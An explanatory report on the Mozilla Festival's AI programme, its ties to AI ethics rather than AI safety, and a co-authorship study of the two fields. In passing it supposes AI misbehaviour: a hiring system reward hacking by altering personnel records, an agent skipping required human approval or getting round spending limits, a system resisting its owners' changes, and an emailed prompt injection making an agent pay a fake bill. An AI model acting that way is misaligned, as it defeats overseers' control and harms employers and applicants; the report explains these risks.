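# MozFest's place in the AI ethics community and its distance from AI safety

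## What is MozFest, and how do AI ethics and AI safety differ?

The Mozilla Festival, or MozFest, is an annual gathering of talks, workshops and art about technology and society. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that owns the company behind the Firefox browser, organises the festival, and Zeina Abi Assy directs it. Activists, technologists, artists, researchers, journalists and policymakers attend. Mozilla's *Mozfest/2025* reports that the 2025 festival had 2,195 participants from 79 countries, 81% of them attending for the first time, and more than 230 sessions over three days. A standard ticket that year cost €399, but Mozilla Festival's *Explore the Schedule* also advertised a €45 community badge that anyone could buy.

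### How the programme comes together

Much of the programme comes from outside the foundation, which issues an open call for proposals. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Festival 2026* (2026) describes more than half of the programme as the joint work of staff and community. Proposals for 2026 were due by 24 May. The festival has six session formats: debates, talks followed by discussion, forums where a group works on a shared problem, labs that teach a skill, project showcases, and installations. In 2025 outsiders could propose four of these (talks, forums, labs and installations), according to Mozilla Festival's *Call for Proposals*.

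Proposers also choose a track, a themed strand of the programme. There were six tracks in 2025 and eight in 2026, with an international team of co-curators leading the eight, according to Opportunities for Youth's *Mozilla Festival 2026 Call for Proposals* (2026). Mozilla has long called its community curators "Wranglers", and an older Mozilla Festival page explains that it "gives Wranglers driving lessons, and then hands them the keys to the car". Curators help shape proposals as well as select them. For one 2026 track, Mozilla Foundation's *Developers Wilding* set out four topics in advance and asked proposers to pick the one closest to their work.

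The foundation makes some programming choices itself. Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Festival 2025* (2025) announced the sociologist Ruha Benjamin as a headline speaker on 8 April 2025, almost two months before that year's call closed. The festival's schedule is limited evidence of its priorities, because a list of accepted sessions doesn't show whether nobody proposed a missing subject or curators and staff passed it over.

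### From Barcelona and back

The first edition, called the Drumbeat Festival, took place in Barcelona on 3–5 November 2010, with the theme "Learning, Freedom and the Web". In the Mozilla Foundation's *MozFest Is Moving To Amsterdam March 2021*, the festival's then director recalled that about 300 people met in tents and drew up the programme in a hotel lobby that morning. London hosted the next nine editions, from 2011 to 2019. The last of them drew 3,000 people under the theme of trustworthy AI, Mozilla's name for AI that respects human agency and whose makers are accountable for what it does. The foundation skipped 2020 because it had decided to move the festival to Amsterdam in March 2021, but COVID-19 pushed that edition online, where it ran on 8–19 March. The festivals of 7–10 March 2022 and 20–24 March 2023 were also virtual, although Mozilla's own list of editions puts Amsterdam beside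 the 2022 dates. A separate local event in Amsterdam was planned for later in March 2022. Smaller regional gatherings, called MozFest House, met in Amsterdam and Kenya in 2023, then in Amsterdam on 11–13 June 2024 and in Lusaka, Zambia, on 20–21 November 2024. The large in-person festival returned to Barcelona on 7–9 November 2025 and met there again on 28–30 October 2026, in a former textile factory. Belshaw (2026), in *What I learned at MozFest 2026*, enjoyed the corridor conversations there even more than the sessions. The festival should stay in Barcelona for 2027 under an agreement described in Barcelona City Council's *Barcelona signs agreement to keep Mozilla Festival in city* (2025).

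### Two communities and one hiring system

MozFest's work on AI belongs to the AI ethics community, which consists of researchers, campaigners and organisations concerned mainly with how AI systems affect rights, fairness and power. The AI safety community is concerned mainly with preventing severe harm from increasingly capable AI, including a loss of human control over it. Both fields became established from the mid-2010s, as organisations began using AI systems, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). A book chapter, *On the Troubled Relation Between AI Ethics and AI Safety* (2026), divides the fields roughly by time, with ethics dealing with the incremental effects of present-day AI and safety putting more weight on the transformative consequences of future AI, including existential risk (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects).

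An ethics researcher studying an AI system that screens job applicants would ask whom it wrongly rejects. For example, the system might mark down women because it learned from ten years of hiring decisions at a company that used to do so. The researcher would also ask whether rejected applicants can find out why and appeal, and whether the employer or the software's maker is liable for mistakes.

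A safety researcher looks at the same system and asks what it would do if it were much more capable. Its makers wanted good employees, but they had to give it a measurable target, such as the share of hires still in the job after a year. A weak system raises that number by reading CVs a little better. A stronger one might favor applicants with few other options because they rarely quit. One with access to the company's software might alter the personnel records used to calculate the number. Safety researchers call both of these reward hacking, which means that a system scores well on its measured target in a way its makers did not intend. Reward hacking is one form of the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

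In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe how safety and ethics researchers diagnose failures differently. Safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective. Ethics researchers trace it to the institutions and history around the system, and ask whose interests the objective serves. A system can have one kind of problem without the other. For example, a screening tool that faithfully carries out a prejudiced employer's wishes has no alignment problem in the narrow sense, but it should still fail an ethics audit. Checking that the tool rejects men and women at equal rates would not reveal whether it had begun to tamper with its records.

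### Evidence, institutions and money

The two fields therefore typically rely on different evidence. Ethics researchers audit systems in the setting where people use them, looking for bias in the data, the model and the resulting decisions. Safety researchers rely heavily on red teaming, deliberately testing a system for failures and misuse before others find them, and on evaluations that check a model for dangerous abilities. They also work on interpretability, the attempt to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings. Audits can identify people the system has already harmed, while red-team results usually need an added argument about whether the behaviour would appear outside the test and how much worse it would get in a stronger model.

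AI ethics research draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science. It has its own academic conferences, such as FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency). Its allies include rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation that was a MozFest programme partner in 2025 and sent four staff members in 2026 (Collings, York and colleagues, 2026, *EFF's Reflections from MozFest 2026*).

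The safety community developed mostly outside universities. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper sharply critical of it, describes a dynamic but insular group with shared methods, its own vocabulary and overlapping sources of funding. The community grew out of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people, and out of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found close-knit networks, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone comes to think alike. *Studying People to Study AI* reports that the field has responded to such criticism by including work on governance and on whole systems as well as models.

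In *Closing the Gap*, Leclerc writes that tech wealth funds AI safety and progressive philanthropy funds AI ethics. He also says that safety researchers often end up working for the labs they study, while ethics researchers are more adversarial towards the labs and get less access. This is one commentator's sketch, and MozFest fits it only loosely. MozFest lists its 2025 sponsors as the Ethereum Foundation, Luminate, the Siegel Family Endowment and the Omidyar Network. Luminate and the Omidyar Network both get their money from Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, so tech wealth also funds some of the ethics side.

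AI ethics and AI safety overlap in practice. Ethics researchers who want transparent decisions and safety researchers who study interpretability both face models whose inner workings nobody can read. In the hiring example, a system that learns to avoid applicants with gaps in their CVs, because those applicants leave sooner, has found a shortcut to its target and has also discriminated against mothers and people who have been ill. The fields don't divide neatly by time either, since a lot of safety research tries to stop today's chatbots from producing harmful text.

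### How far apart the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller tested whether researchers in two fields that overlap this much also work together, by looking at who writes papers with whom. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics, safety or security. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. That filter let in a lot of irrelevant work, so they had a language model judge whether each paper's main topic was AI ethics or AI safety. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

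A paper counted as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list (2,874 papers), pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list (2,959), and mixed if it had keywords from both (609, or 9.5%). Authors were classified in the same way, based on their papers. Some of the list choices are debatable. "Explainability" is on the safety list, while "AI governance" and "trustworthy AI", Mozilla's own phrase, are on the ethics list.

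The main measure is homophily, the share of co-authorship ties that join two people from the same camp. To keep the network usable, Roytburg and Miller restricted it to the 4,564 authors with two or more papers in the sample. Homophily was 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety authors alone, and 68.2% for ethics authors alone.

The overall figure is consistent with the two lower percentages, even though it is higher than both. For every 100 ties between a safety author and an ethics author, those percentages imply about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics. That makes 491 ties out of 591 inside a camp, or 83.1%. This matches the reported figure only if the calculation leaves out every tie that involves a mixed author, and mixed authors are 51% of the network. The paper's claim that over four in five collaborations stay within one camp is therefore too strong, because the figure covers only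 the half of the network that has kept entirely to one side. The separation within that half is real. If its 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors had paired up without regard to camp, only about half of their ties would have stayed inside one.

Roytburg and Miller also traced the shortest chains of co-authors leading from a safety author to an ethics author. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of these chains, and the top 5% were on 88.1%. (The paper's abstract gives the second figure for the top 5% of *papers*, but the results table gives it for authors.) Most of this concentration comes from the ordinary shape of academic co-authorship, in which a few prolific people link everyone else, and the divide between the fields adds a little. When the researchers shuffled the ethics and safety labels at random across the same network, the top 1% were still on 52.9% of the chains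 and the top 5% on 86.4%.

A better sign that these few people matter is that homophily rises to 85.8% when the 100 best-connected authors are removed from the network, and to 90.7% when 400 are. The evidence from distance is more mixed. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled, so the fields are farther apart than chance would predict. But only 15.0% of pairs within ethics can reach each other in five steps, so some of the distance between the fields seems to come from ethics research being scattered.

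Low co-authorship also doesn't show how the two sides regard each other. *Studying People to Study AI* cites four patterns that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh identified among researchers: radical confrontation, disengagement, compartmentalised coexistence (sharing venues with little real exchange) and critical bridging (working together despite the disagreement). Any of the first three would produce few joint papers.

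A larger gap for this report is that the sample contains only conference papers. It leaves out the preprints, company reports and forum posts where much safety work appears, as well as festivals and campaigns. Running a MozFest workshop together, for example, does not link two people in this network. The 83.1% therefore describes researchers, and MozFest's distance from AI safety has to be judged from its sessions and speakers.

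## Which AI problems and which people fill the MozFest programme?

Mozilla's trustworthy AI working groups, which began in 2020, kept some of the festival's work going between editions. MozillaWiki's *Working Groups* describes them as an extension of the festival that met regularly online. The first round was for technical people, and one of its teams, Zen of ML, tried to write design principles for machine learning. Mozilla set up two groups for the next round in 2021. One, with more than 400 members around the world, brought together AI builders with funders and policymakers interested in technical products and standards. The other was for activists, artists, journalists, organisers and researchers.

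The two groups' projects had a lot in common. Fair EVA, from the builders' group, was a toolkit for testing whether voice assistants work equally well for all speakers. A civil society team planned to audit the algorithms of delivery apps in Ecuador and use the results to help couriers defend their labour rights and unionise. Both teams started from people whom an existing product might be treating badly. Even MOSafely, the project with safety in its name, was about software that spots risky online behaviour among young people, not about AI systems escaping their makers' control.

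Another round ran from September 2022 to April 2023. According to Mozilla Festival's *Trustworthy AI Working Groups*, the builders now also wanted a wider range of people to help make AI. One team piloted an app called Kwanele, and others built virtual worlds about misinformation and reproductive rights for the 2023 festival.

### Bias and power at the 2025 festival

The 2025 theme was "Unlearning", which the organisers used to mean questioning the defaults of today's technology. Mozilla Festival's *Themes and Tracks* lists six tracks: default design, harmful tech systems, traditional profit models, power in tech governance, default security, and "tech immateriality", on the physical and environmental toll of AI. The festival advertised more than 270 sessions, somewhat more than Mozilla counted afterwards.

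Most of the AI sessions in Mozilla Festival's session descriptions were about who controls current systems and whom they hurt. A few sessions dealt with AGI or red teaming. Many others had nothing to do with AI, such as an embroidered tribute to Bitcoin and a lab where people decorated cookies to learn about rushed software.

Ruha Benjamin opened the festival with Nabiha Syed, the Mozilla Foundation's executive director. The sociologist Alex Hanna was in the audience, and Hanna's *MozFest 2025* (2025) lists seven notions that Benjamin wanted people to unlearn, including innovation as social progress and technology as "self-propelling". Benjamin also asked who owns the future, and then whether anyone should. Mozilla Festival (2025) describes the talk's subject as digital bias and the myths behind laws and institutions. This idea of bias covers more than unequal error rates. An auditor can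 measure how often a hiring tool wrongly rejects women without learning who decided that software should screen job applicants at all.

Other speakers were more specific. Alia ElKattan and two colleagues, who had shown a game about biased hiring algorithms at MozFest in 2018, returned with a forum on why chatbots aren't neutral either. Kartikeya Srivastava and Cathy Zhang criticised the American, European and Chinese approaches to governing AI for leaving out the people it affects. They offered Barcelona's own AI strategy as a better model. It gives citizens some oversight of the city's algorithms.

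### Surveillance, from borders to private chats

Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International and Coline Schupfer had participants map acts of resistance to border violence. Hanna mentions a campaign in Oakland, California, against renewing a contract for surveillance cameras, and also people who make fun of the hardware. In another forum, Hanna Pishchyk and two colleagues used cases from Serbia, Georgia and Brazil to examine "smart cities", including facial recognition and predictive policing, which uses past crime data to forecast where crime will happen or who will commit it. They argued that these systems harm already marginalised people most.

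Claire Pershan's forum was about a European Union bill that critics call Chat Control. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to combat child sexual abuse. It would have made messaging services scan private chats, including end-to-end encrypted ones, which only the sender and recipient can read. Ordinary software can match images against a list of known abuse material, but detecting new images, or an adult grooming a child, requires AI to classify content that isn't on any list. The AI will sometimes flag innocent people.

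Negotiators have since given the bill's opponents part of what they wanted by provisionally leaving encrypted content out, according to anoni.net's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). They still disagree about whether providers may choose to scan unencrypted messages for new material and grooming, and whether a judge should have to approve it. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported that a temporary law keeps voluntary scanning legal in the meantime. The talks are due to end on 8 December 2026. Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026) reports that civil society groups fear negotiators are putting surveillance back into the bill.

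### Who should control data?

A panel on AI training data brought together people whose interests conflict. Some panellists came from Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, and Common Crawl, which archives large parts of the public web. Many developers train language models on that archive. Other panellists came from Meta, Creative Commons, the University of South Africa and Mozilla's own Data Collective. Common Crawl (2026) recalls that the panellists often disagreed and that they discussed how communities can govern the data they share. Speakers of a small language face a dilemma, because a model trained on little of their language will serve them badly, but once they put recordings and texts online for training, they lose most of their say over who else uses them.

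Brandi Geurkink, Peter Chapman and their fellow panellists wanted companies to publish more data. They presented a framework from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology and information, that specifies the minimum data platforms should make public, in which format and under what circumstances. EU law already requires some disclosure, but there is no agreement on exactly which data it should cover. With a common minimum, a public health researcher could follow a false medical claim across several platforms without negotiating with each company.

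Hanna herself spoke in the privacy debate on 7 November 2025. She is director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and her opponent was Udbhav Tiwari, a vice-president at the encrypted messaging service Signal. Mozilla Festival's *Unlearning Privacy* billed the debate as a conflict between privacy as a right and data as a public resource. By Hanna's account, they agreed on a good deal, including that privacy should not be a privilege for people who can afford it. She then made two arguments.

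Her first argument is that privacy is not a solved technical problem. She has in mind methods such as federated learning and differential privacy. In federated learning, a model trains on people's own devices and only the adjustments to the model go back to the company. Differential privacy means adding random noise to a result so that it reveals little about whether any one person was in the data. Formally, take any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person's record, and any set S of possible results. A procedure M is ε-differentially private if

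P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

With ε = 0.1, for example, one person's presence can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. This guarantee is strong but narrow, because it doesn't cover whether the company should have collected the data or what it may do with an accurate statistic about a group of people.

Hanna doesn't think a better technique could also cover those questions. She draws on Deirdre Mulligan and others, who call privacy an "essentially contested concept". People disagree about what privacy is, and their views shift as technology and society change, but an engineer has to settle on one meaning before building anything.

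Hanna's example is Recall, a Windows feature that records what appears on a computer's screen so that the user can search it later. Although the record stays on the user's own machine, security researchers quickly showed how an outsider could get at it. An abusive partner could also search Recall and find everything the user had viewed while planning to leave, even if the user had browsed in private mode and cleared the history.

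Better security can stop the remote attack on Recall, so a defender of technical solutions could fairly blame that risk on bad engineering. It does less against the abusive partner, who may know the password or be able to demand it. Hanna concludes that privacy law isn't enough without limits on what companies may collect, even on people's own devices. Signal fits that conclusion quite well, though it also shows how much good design can do, since its encryption prevents the company from reading messages or handing over their contents.

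Hanna's second argument is that public information doesn't come with permission to combine it. Suppose a news photo shows a woman at a protest, her employer's website has her picture and name, and a property register lists her address. Each of these is fairly harmless alone, but together they reveal where a protester lives. Hanna's real example is US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which relies on the company Palantir to merge data about people. One session in Mozilla Festival's *Where Data Defenders Unite* (2025) let participants try something similar by re-identifying people in a supposedly anonymous dataset.

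She is right about the danger, but a general rule against combining public data would also restrict work that other speakers came to the festival to promote. Common Crawl exists to gather public web pages, and researchers who study platforms need data in bulk. The Knight-Georgetown framework focuses on "high-influence" platform data, which suggests a possible compromise: researchers could get bulk data on widely seen posts and accounts, but not on ordinary people's posts.

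### Data centres, minerals and war

Data centres came up often. Alix Dunn, moderating a panel on them on the first morning, remarked that it wasn't even the first. Computer Says Maybe's *computer says mozfest 2025* (2025), an episode of Dunn's podcast, includes part of the discussion. Pablo Jiménez Arandia, a journalist, had visited villages beside Microsoft's new data centres in Querétaro, Mexico. People there lost their water supply almost daily, and they didn't know that data centres use water for cooling. The authorities had not made the company disclose how much water it would need. Jiménez Arandia said Microsoft couldn't connect to the national grid in time, so it installed gas generators.

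Paz Peña, a Mozilla fellow, described places where residents had gone to court. During a severe drought in Uruguay, the government refused to say how much water a planned Google data centre would use, claiming the figure was a corporate secret. A court rejected that argument. In Chile, a court told the government to consider climate change when assessing a Google data centre in Santiago.

Tessa Pang of the investigative group Lighthouse Reports said that after a local victory, the company may just build nearby instead. She said campaigners feel guilty about this and that some groups are now trying to coordinate between towns. The panellists chose striking cases, which are good evidence of secrecy and of harm to particular places, but much weaker evidence of how much of a country's water or electricity AI uses.

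Kambale Musavuli, from the Center for Research on the Congo-Kinshasa, spoke about an earlier stage of the supply chain, the mining of cobalt, coltan and lithium in the Congo. According to Hanna, he connected the violence and corruption around the mines to the demand for chips and batteries and to arms manufacturers such as Lockheed. *Who gets to scale?* (Dunn, 2025) had announced a panel on how the defence industry uses AI. Abeba Birhane, a researcher who audits AI systems, gave the full version of a talk that, according to Computer Says Maybe, someone had tried to censor at the AI for Good conference earlier that year. She said that at MozFest she could speak openly about Israel's contracts with Google and Microsoft.

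War also came up unplanned, during the debate on regulation. The moderator referred to Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, as "he/she/whatever", apparently because Tang had said backstage that any of these was fine. Sasha Costanza-Chock, who writes about design and justice, took the microphone to explain why this had upset trans people in the audience, then asked what regulation could do to withdraw AI systems from use in Gaza. On the Sunday, the organisers added an unscheduled panel on trans people and technology to the main stage.

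### More room for builders in 2026

The festival used to be less political. Helen Turvey, a Mozilla board member who has attended every edition except the first, told Computer Says Maybe that the early ones were mostly about technology. Friends of hers had sometimes felt unwelcome because their ideas were too political, or because of their race or gender. Syed was pleased with the change but wanted to bring back some of the old hacker culture and make space for young people.

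The theme of MozFest 2026 was "Wilding", after the practice of letting land regenerate by itself. ComAI's *Phillip Engelhardt at Mozilla Festival 2026* (2026) reports that more than 2,000 people came. Mozilla Foundation gave separate tracks to software developers, start-up founders and teenagers aged 13 to 17. The other five tracks covered advocacy, local knowledge, systems (including open source and platform accountability), nature, and art. In *Wilding at Mozilla Festival*, Abi Assy (2026) wrote that what people build matters more than what they resist. Her examples included communities making datasets in their own languages and technologists who refuse to let their work fuel wars.

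The developers' track had ten sessions. Mozilla Foundation wanted them to cover open-source AI systems that a company could actually run, AI on devices people already own, common standards, and the security of AI agents. Elsewhere in the programme, the head of the Tor Project, which runs an anonymous browsing network, was due to speak on a panel about community-owned digital futures, according to the organisation's *Mozilla Festival 2026 (MozFest), Barcelona*.

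Phillip Engelhardt, a researcher with the ComAI group, went to the festival to study how people there talk about the future of AI. He was especially interested in Public AI, meaning AI built and run as shared public infrastructure rather than as a commercial product. ComAI has described the aims of his fieldwork but has not yet announced any findings.

The idea already had supporters at MozFest. Common Crawl says that builders at a workshop the day before the 2025 festival discussed how to get public AI out of the lab and into public use. They saw data as a major bottleneck, partly because useful data is scarce and the law on using it is unclear. Some of them then visited the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which trained the models for ALIA, a Spanish project to develop AI in all of the country's co-official languages.

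Belshaw gives a more hands-on account of 2026 from the Open Source House, a tent for open-source projects. Dave Buckley of OpenMined, which makes privacy software, compared today's AI to the mainframes of the past, when users depended on one central machine. He thinks AI should be a network instead. His project combines several open models, and he showed three of them together beating a leading commercial model at half the cost. The models can check each other's output, and the system keeps running if one goes down.

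The idea is attractive, but the result comes from the project's own presentation, and a win on some tasks may not carry over to others. Checking also helps less than it might seem to, because models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes.

### Refusing AI or building it differently

The campaigners and the builders mostly agree that too few companies have too much power over AI. On the data-centre panel, Jiménez Arandia said that an elite in Silicon Valley had chosen the kind of AI everyone now gets, and that other kinds were possible. Among the builders, Peter Wilson of Mozilla.ai argues in a blog post, quoted by Belshaw, that AI infrastructure tends towards monopoly because a company that already has a region's data centres, power contracts and skilled workers is very hard to compete with. He would like this infrastructure to be treated as a utility, perhaps with cooperative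 or municipal ownership.

This would answer some of the complaints from Mexico and Uruguay. A publicly owned data centre would have less excuse to keep its water use secret, for instance. But it would still need water, even if it ran only open-source models, so people whose taps run dry may not want it to exist at all.

The same disagreement comes up over bias. The Fair EVA team wanted voice assistants to work equally well for everyone, and assumed that people should have them. Costanza-Chock has written about airport body scanners that flag trans travellers as anomalies. At the 2025 panel, Costanza-Chock rejected the obvious fix, a scanner that recognises trans bodies, arguing that a more inclusive scanner would still be part of a system of border control that should be abolished.

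Still, many people at MozFest do both. Veronyka Gimenes, who was on the same panel, belongs to a Brazilian collective that received a lot of hateful comments online. The collective used them to train a model that detects anti-LGBT hate in Brazilian Portuguese. Hanna says no such model existed before. Dunn, whose sessions were among the most critical of the industry, doesn't think Mozilla can ignore AI. But she worries that the industry sets the agenda by insisting that everyone talk about AI, and that Mozilla could become complicit in the worst of AI politics if it experiments carelessly.

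The two positions are hardest to reconcile over war. In 2026 Mahmoudi, who ran the border session, and Marwa Fatafta issued a joint statement calling on AI companies to stop selling their products for military use. Computer Says Maybe reports that they also want governments to stop buying these products. A company that sells access to its model can refuse to sell to an army. The makers of an open-weight model can forbid military use in the licence, but they have no practical way to stop an army that has already downloaded the model.

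## How far has MozFest taken up the risks of advanced AI?

MozFest has rarely addressed the risks of advanced AI. Most of the related sessions either criticise the idea of AGI (artificial general intelligence, a disputed term for AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) or apply safety methods to systems people already use. In the available programmes, only one session asked participants directly what could go wrong with much more capable AI.

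Those programmes are incomplete, so a subject's absence from them is weak evidence that the festival left it out. The 2025 descriptions available from Mozilla Festival cover 56 sessions, about a quarter of the more than 230 that Mozilla counted. If the 56 were a random sample of 230, a subject with five sessions in the full programme would still be absent about 24% of the time, and a subject with ten sessions about 6% of the time. The festival could easily have held a few more sessions on AI safety that year, but probably not a whole strand of them. There is less evidence for 2026, because the text of Mozilla Foundation's *Schedule* (2026) gives the dates and the theme but no sessions, which leaves mainly the track descriptions.

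### AGI as hype and as a joke

In 2025 Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves gave a talk on what he calls "AGI deep hype". Deep hype is the promise that a technology will transform civilisation at some distant date. Nobody can check such a promise, so it can keep attracting money for much longer than ordinary hype, which fades if a breakthrough promised soon doesn't come. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI suits deep hype well because people disagree about what AGI is and whether anyone can build it.

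Belsunces Gonçalves traces the idea of AGI to the way venture capitalists imagine the future. They profit by backing an industry before it exists, so they need other people to believe it is coming. That belief brings in money and infrastructure, which make the imagined technology more real. He calls such stories "sociotechnical fictions". They also affect who seems entitled to make decisions. If AGI is inevitable, there is little point in asking whether anyone should build it, and the investors paying for it look like the right people to guide humanity's future.

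Belsunces Gonçalves ends the argument by saying that leading American venture capitalists combine a libertarian view of technology with longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Building AGI then looks like a moral duty, because its backers expect it to protect humanity from existential risk. So existential risk appears in the talk as part of the sales pitch for AGI. The talk's description doesn't mention the safety researchers who cite the same risk as a reason to hold off on building it.

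Belsunces Gonçalves also ran a forum on hype with Pierre Depaz. They argued that promoters make an opportunity seem about to disappear so that investors and governments commit before anyone has evaluated the technology. The forum's description doesn't single out AGI.

Louis Barclay, a senior fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, preferred to make fun of the industry. In his 2025 lab, ten groups each combined a theme, such as people trying to live forever, with a format, such as a fake start-up or a new law. They presented the results with a straight face. The lab covered technology in general, but Barclay advertised it with projects including the Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers, a spoof research institute.

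The centre's website, *Who aligns the aligners?*, starts from the premise that thousands of researchers are racing to solve alignment but can't agree whether a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone or enslave and torture them. The centre offers to absorb all the other centres. A clock on the site counts down to its next prediction of when AGI will arrive, and its newsletter supposedly has 250,000 AI agents and three humans as readers.

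The site also displays the logos of 31 "AI alignment organizations", with a disclaimer of any connection to them. They include safety groups such as FAR.AI and ethics bodies such as the AI Now Institute and the Institute for Ethics in AI, so Barclay is mocking the number of AI institutes as well as the fear of superintelligence. He reports that Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Yann LeCun, all well-known critics of the idea that AI will take over, shared the project.

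### Testing the systems people already use

Ayşegül Güzel's 2025 lab on red teaming was much closer to the work of the safety community. Participants probed generative AI models for weaknesses, biases and ways to misuse them. Güzel wanted people with no experience to learn why such testing matters and how to design an exercise of their own. She invited policymakers, students and ethicists as well as developers.

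Güzel asked how "secure, safe, and aligned" generative AI is, and called red teaming indispensable for evaluating the most advanced models. But the failures she listed were harmful content, misinformation, bias and security flaws, which would also interest an ethics auditor. Testing for loss of control usually takes a different set-up. For example, researchers might give a model a long task and access to software, then watch whether it switches off a check that slows it down. Beginners with laptops can't easily do that in one session.

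In 2025, Onur Alp Soner also used the vocabulary of AI safety, promising examples of "AI misalignment" in a talk on the hidden risks of cloud software. His main point, though, was that organisations should own the infrastructure they depend on.

In 2026 the developers' track included a strand called "Agents in the Wild". AI agents are systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software, websites or accounts. Mozilla Foundation asked for sessions on how secure agents are, how to test them against attackers, and what "secure enough to deploy" means when companies are already selling them. It especially wanted people responsible for a threat model, which describes who might attack a system and how. Speakers had to bring something concrete, such as a working system or a benchmark. The strand was one of four topics in a track of ten sessions, so it probably filled two or three.

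Agent security overlaps with AI safety but does not cover all of it. Suppose a company has an agent that reads incoming email and pays invoices. An attacker could hide instructions in an email that make the agent pay a fake bill, which is a security problem. But even without an attacker, an agent told to clear the backlog by Friday might skip the required human approval because waiting for it takes too long, which is an alignment problem.

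A spending limit that the agent can't change would reduce the damage in both cases. Developers who come to MozFest to learn about security may therefore learn something useful for AI safety, even if nobody uses the term. But the limit only works while the agent can't get around it. Safety researchers worry about what happens once it can, which the published description of the strand doesn't cover.

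### A workshop on worst cases

The 2025 forum on chatbots and neutrality was the only session to address more capable AI directly. It was a sequel to *Survival of the Best Fit*, the hiring-bias game from MozFest 2018. In *What's the worst that can happen?*, ElKattan and Jihyun wanted to return to the game's questions, such as who defines fairness, now that language models were part of daily life.

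They planned the forum in three parts. Groups would first imagine the worst futures that language models and "near-AGI" could make possible in areas such as healthcare, employment and security, with some looking one year ahead and others as far as two decades. Everyone would then hear how developers train language models, how people attack them, and what regulation already exists. Finally, the groups would design ways to prevent the futures they had imagined, by changing the models or how they are governed.

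Groups could easily have raised the safety community's concerns in this format. A group thinking about employment in twenty years could have started with a biased hiring tool and ended with a system that runs the whole company and resists its owners' attempts to change it. But the description was only a plan, so it doesn't show which futures the groups chose.

The organisers' emphasis was instead on getting participants to unlearn the idea that language models are neutral. They argued that human values still drive the design of these models, so people can shape them. That argument fits the hiring game well, but alignment researchers also worry that developers might choose good values and still fail to get them into the system. If the researchers are right, having a more representative group choose the values would help, but it wouldn't be enough.

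For an installation at the same festival, Swarna Manjari, Kriti Bajpai and a colleague imagined the year 2050, when a "monstrous technology" governs people. They built a graveyard for the workers who had labelled data and moderated videos to create it. After dark, visitors could play a card game in which masters hire and fire while workers protest or form unions. The imagined AI was about as powerful as any that safety researchers fear, but the artists focused on who had done the work and who had profited.

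### Near misses in 2023 and 2024

The evidence for earlier years consists mostly of session titles and does not cover 2021 or 2022. MozFest's *Schedule changes* (2023) lists about 475 sessions, all marked as cancelled in July 2023. They seem to have been removed from the schedule after the events were over, since the list includes a keynote by Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, which MozFest confirms she gave. None of the titles mentions alignment or a loss of control.

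The closest MozFest has come to the risks of advanced AI is "Reward Reports: Documenting the Dynamics of Increasingly Capable AI Systems", by Thomas Krendl Gilbert. His project grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, such as points in a game. In Mozilla Foundation's *Reward Reports*, Gilbert says people in AI safety had been watching this technique for some time, but he saw too little work on its risks in different areas of human life. He thinks any machine-learning system in effect reinforces the people who use it, whether or not its developers used reinforcement learning.

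Gilbert told Mozilla Foundation that a reward report would track how a person's mental health changes when they spend hours a day on social media, or how traffic changes as self-driving cars spread. Ordinary documentation, by contrast, might explain why an algorithm showed someone a particular post. Reward reports combine safety researchers' interest in what a system is learning to maximise with ethics researchers' interest in what happens to people. The session on reward reports probably did more than any other in the available programmes to bring the two fields together.

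MozFest published fuller descriptions of some sessions planned for 2023, and about 22 of the available ones are substantive. Rupa Singh, who led a discussion of AI ethics and Buddhism, asked what would happen if technology "starts conspiring against us", but answered in terms of propaganda, surveillance and autonomous weapons rather than AI takeover. Singh called technology "just a driver of human intentions", which largely rules out a system with aims of its own.

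Star Spider and Andy Forest proposed a workshop on whether an AI could be sentient and have rights, soon after a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, insisted that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. The proposal concerned people's possible obligations to an advanced AI rather than the dangers it might pose to them. The session is missing from the later list, so it may never have taken place.

The only title containing the word "alignment" is in the 2024 programme. MozFest (2024) listed about 75 sessions in Amsterdam, including a pilot for an "AI alignment assembly", a public discussion in which citizens say what they hope for and fear from AI. In *Harnessing plural and citizen input to create better AI democratic alignment*, Medien wanted the citizens' answers to guide lawmakers.

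Medien used the safety community's terms loosely. He wrote that AGI was already taking over roles people used to perform and that several countries had passed laws to manage it, which makes sense only if he meant the AI of 2024. He used "alignment" to mean that AI and the laws on it should fit what citizens want. An assembly can help settle what an AI system should do, but engineers would still have to make the system do it.

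### Mozilla's own meeting on AI safety

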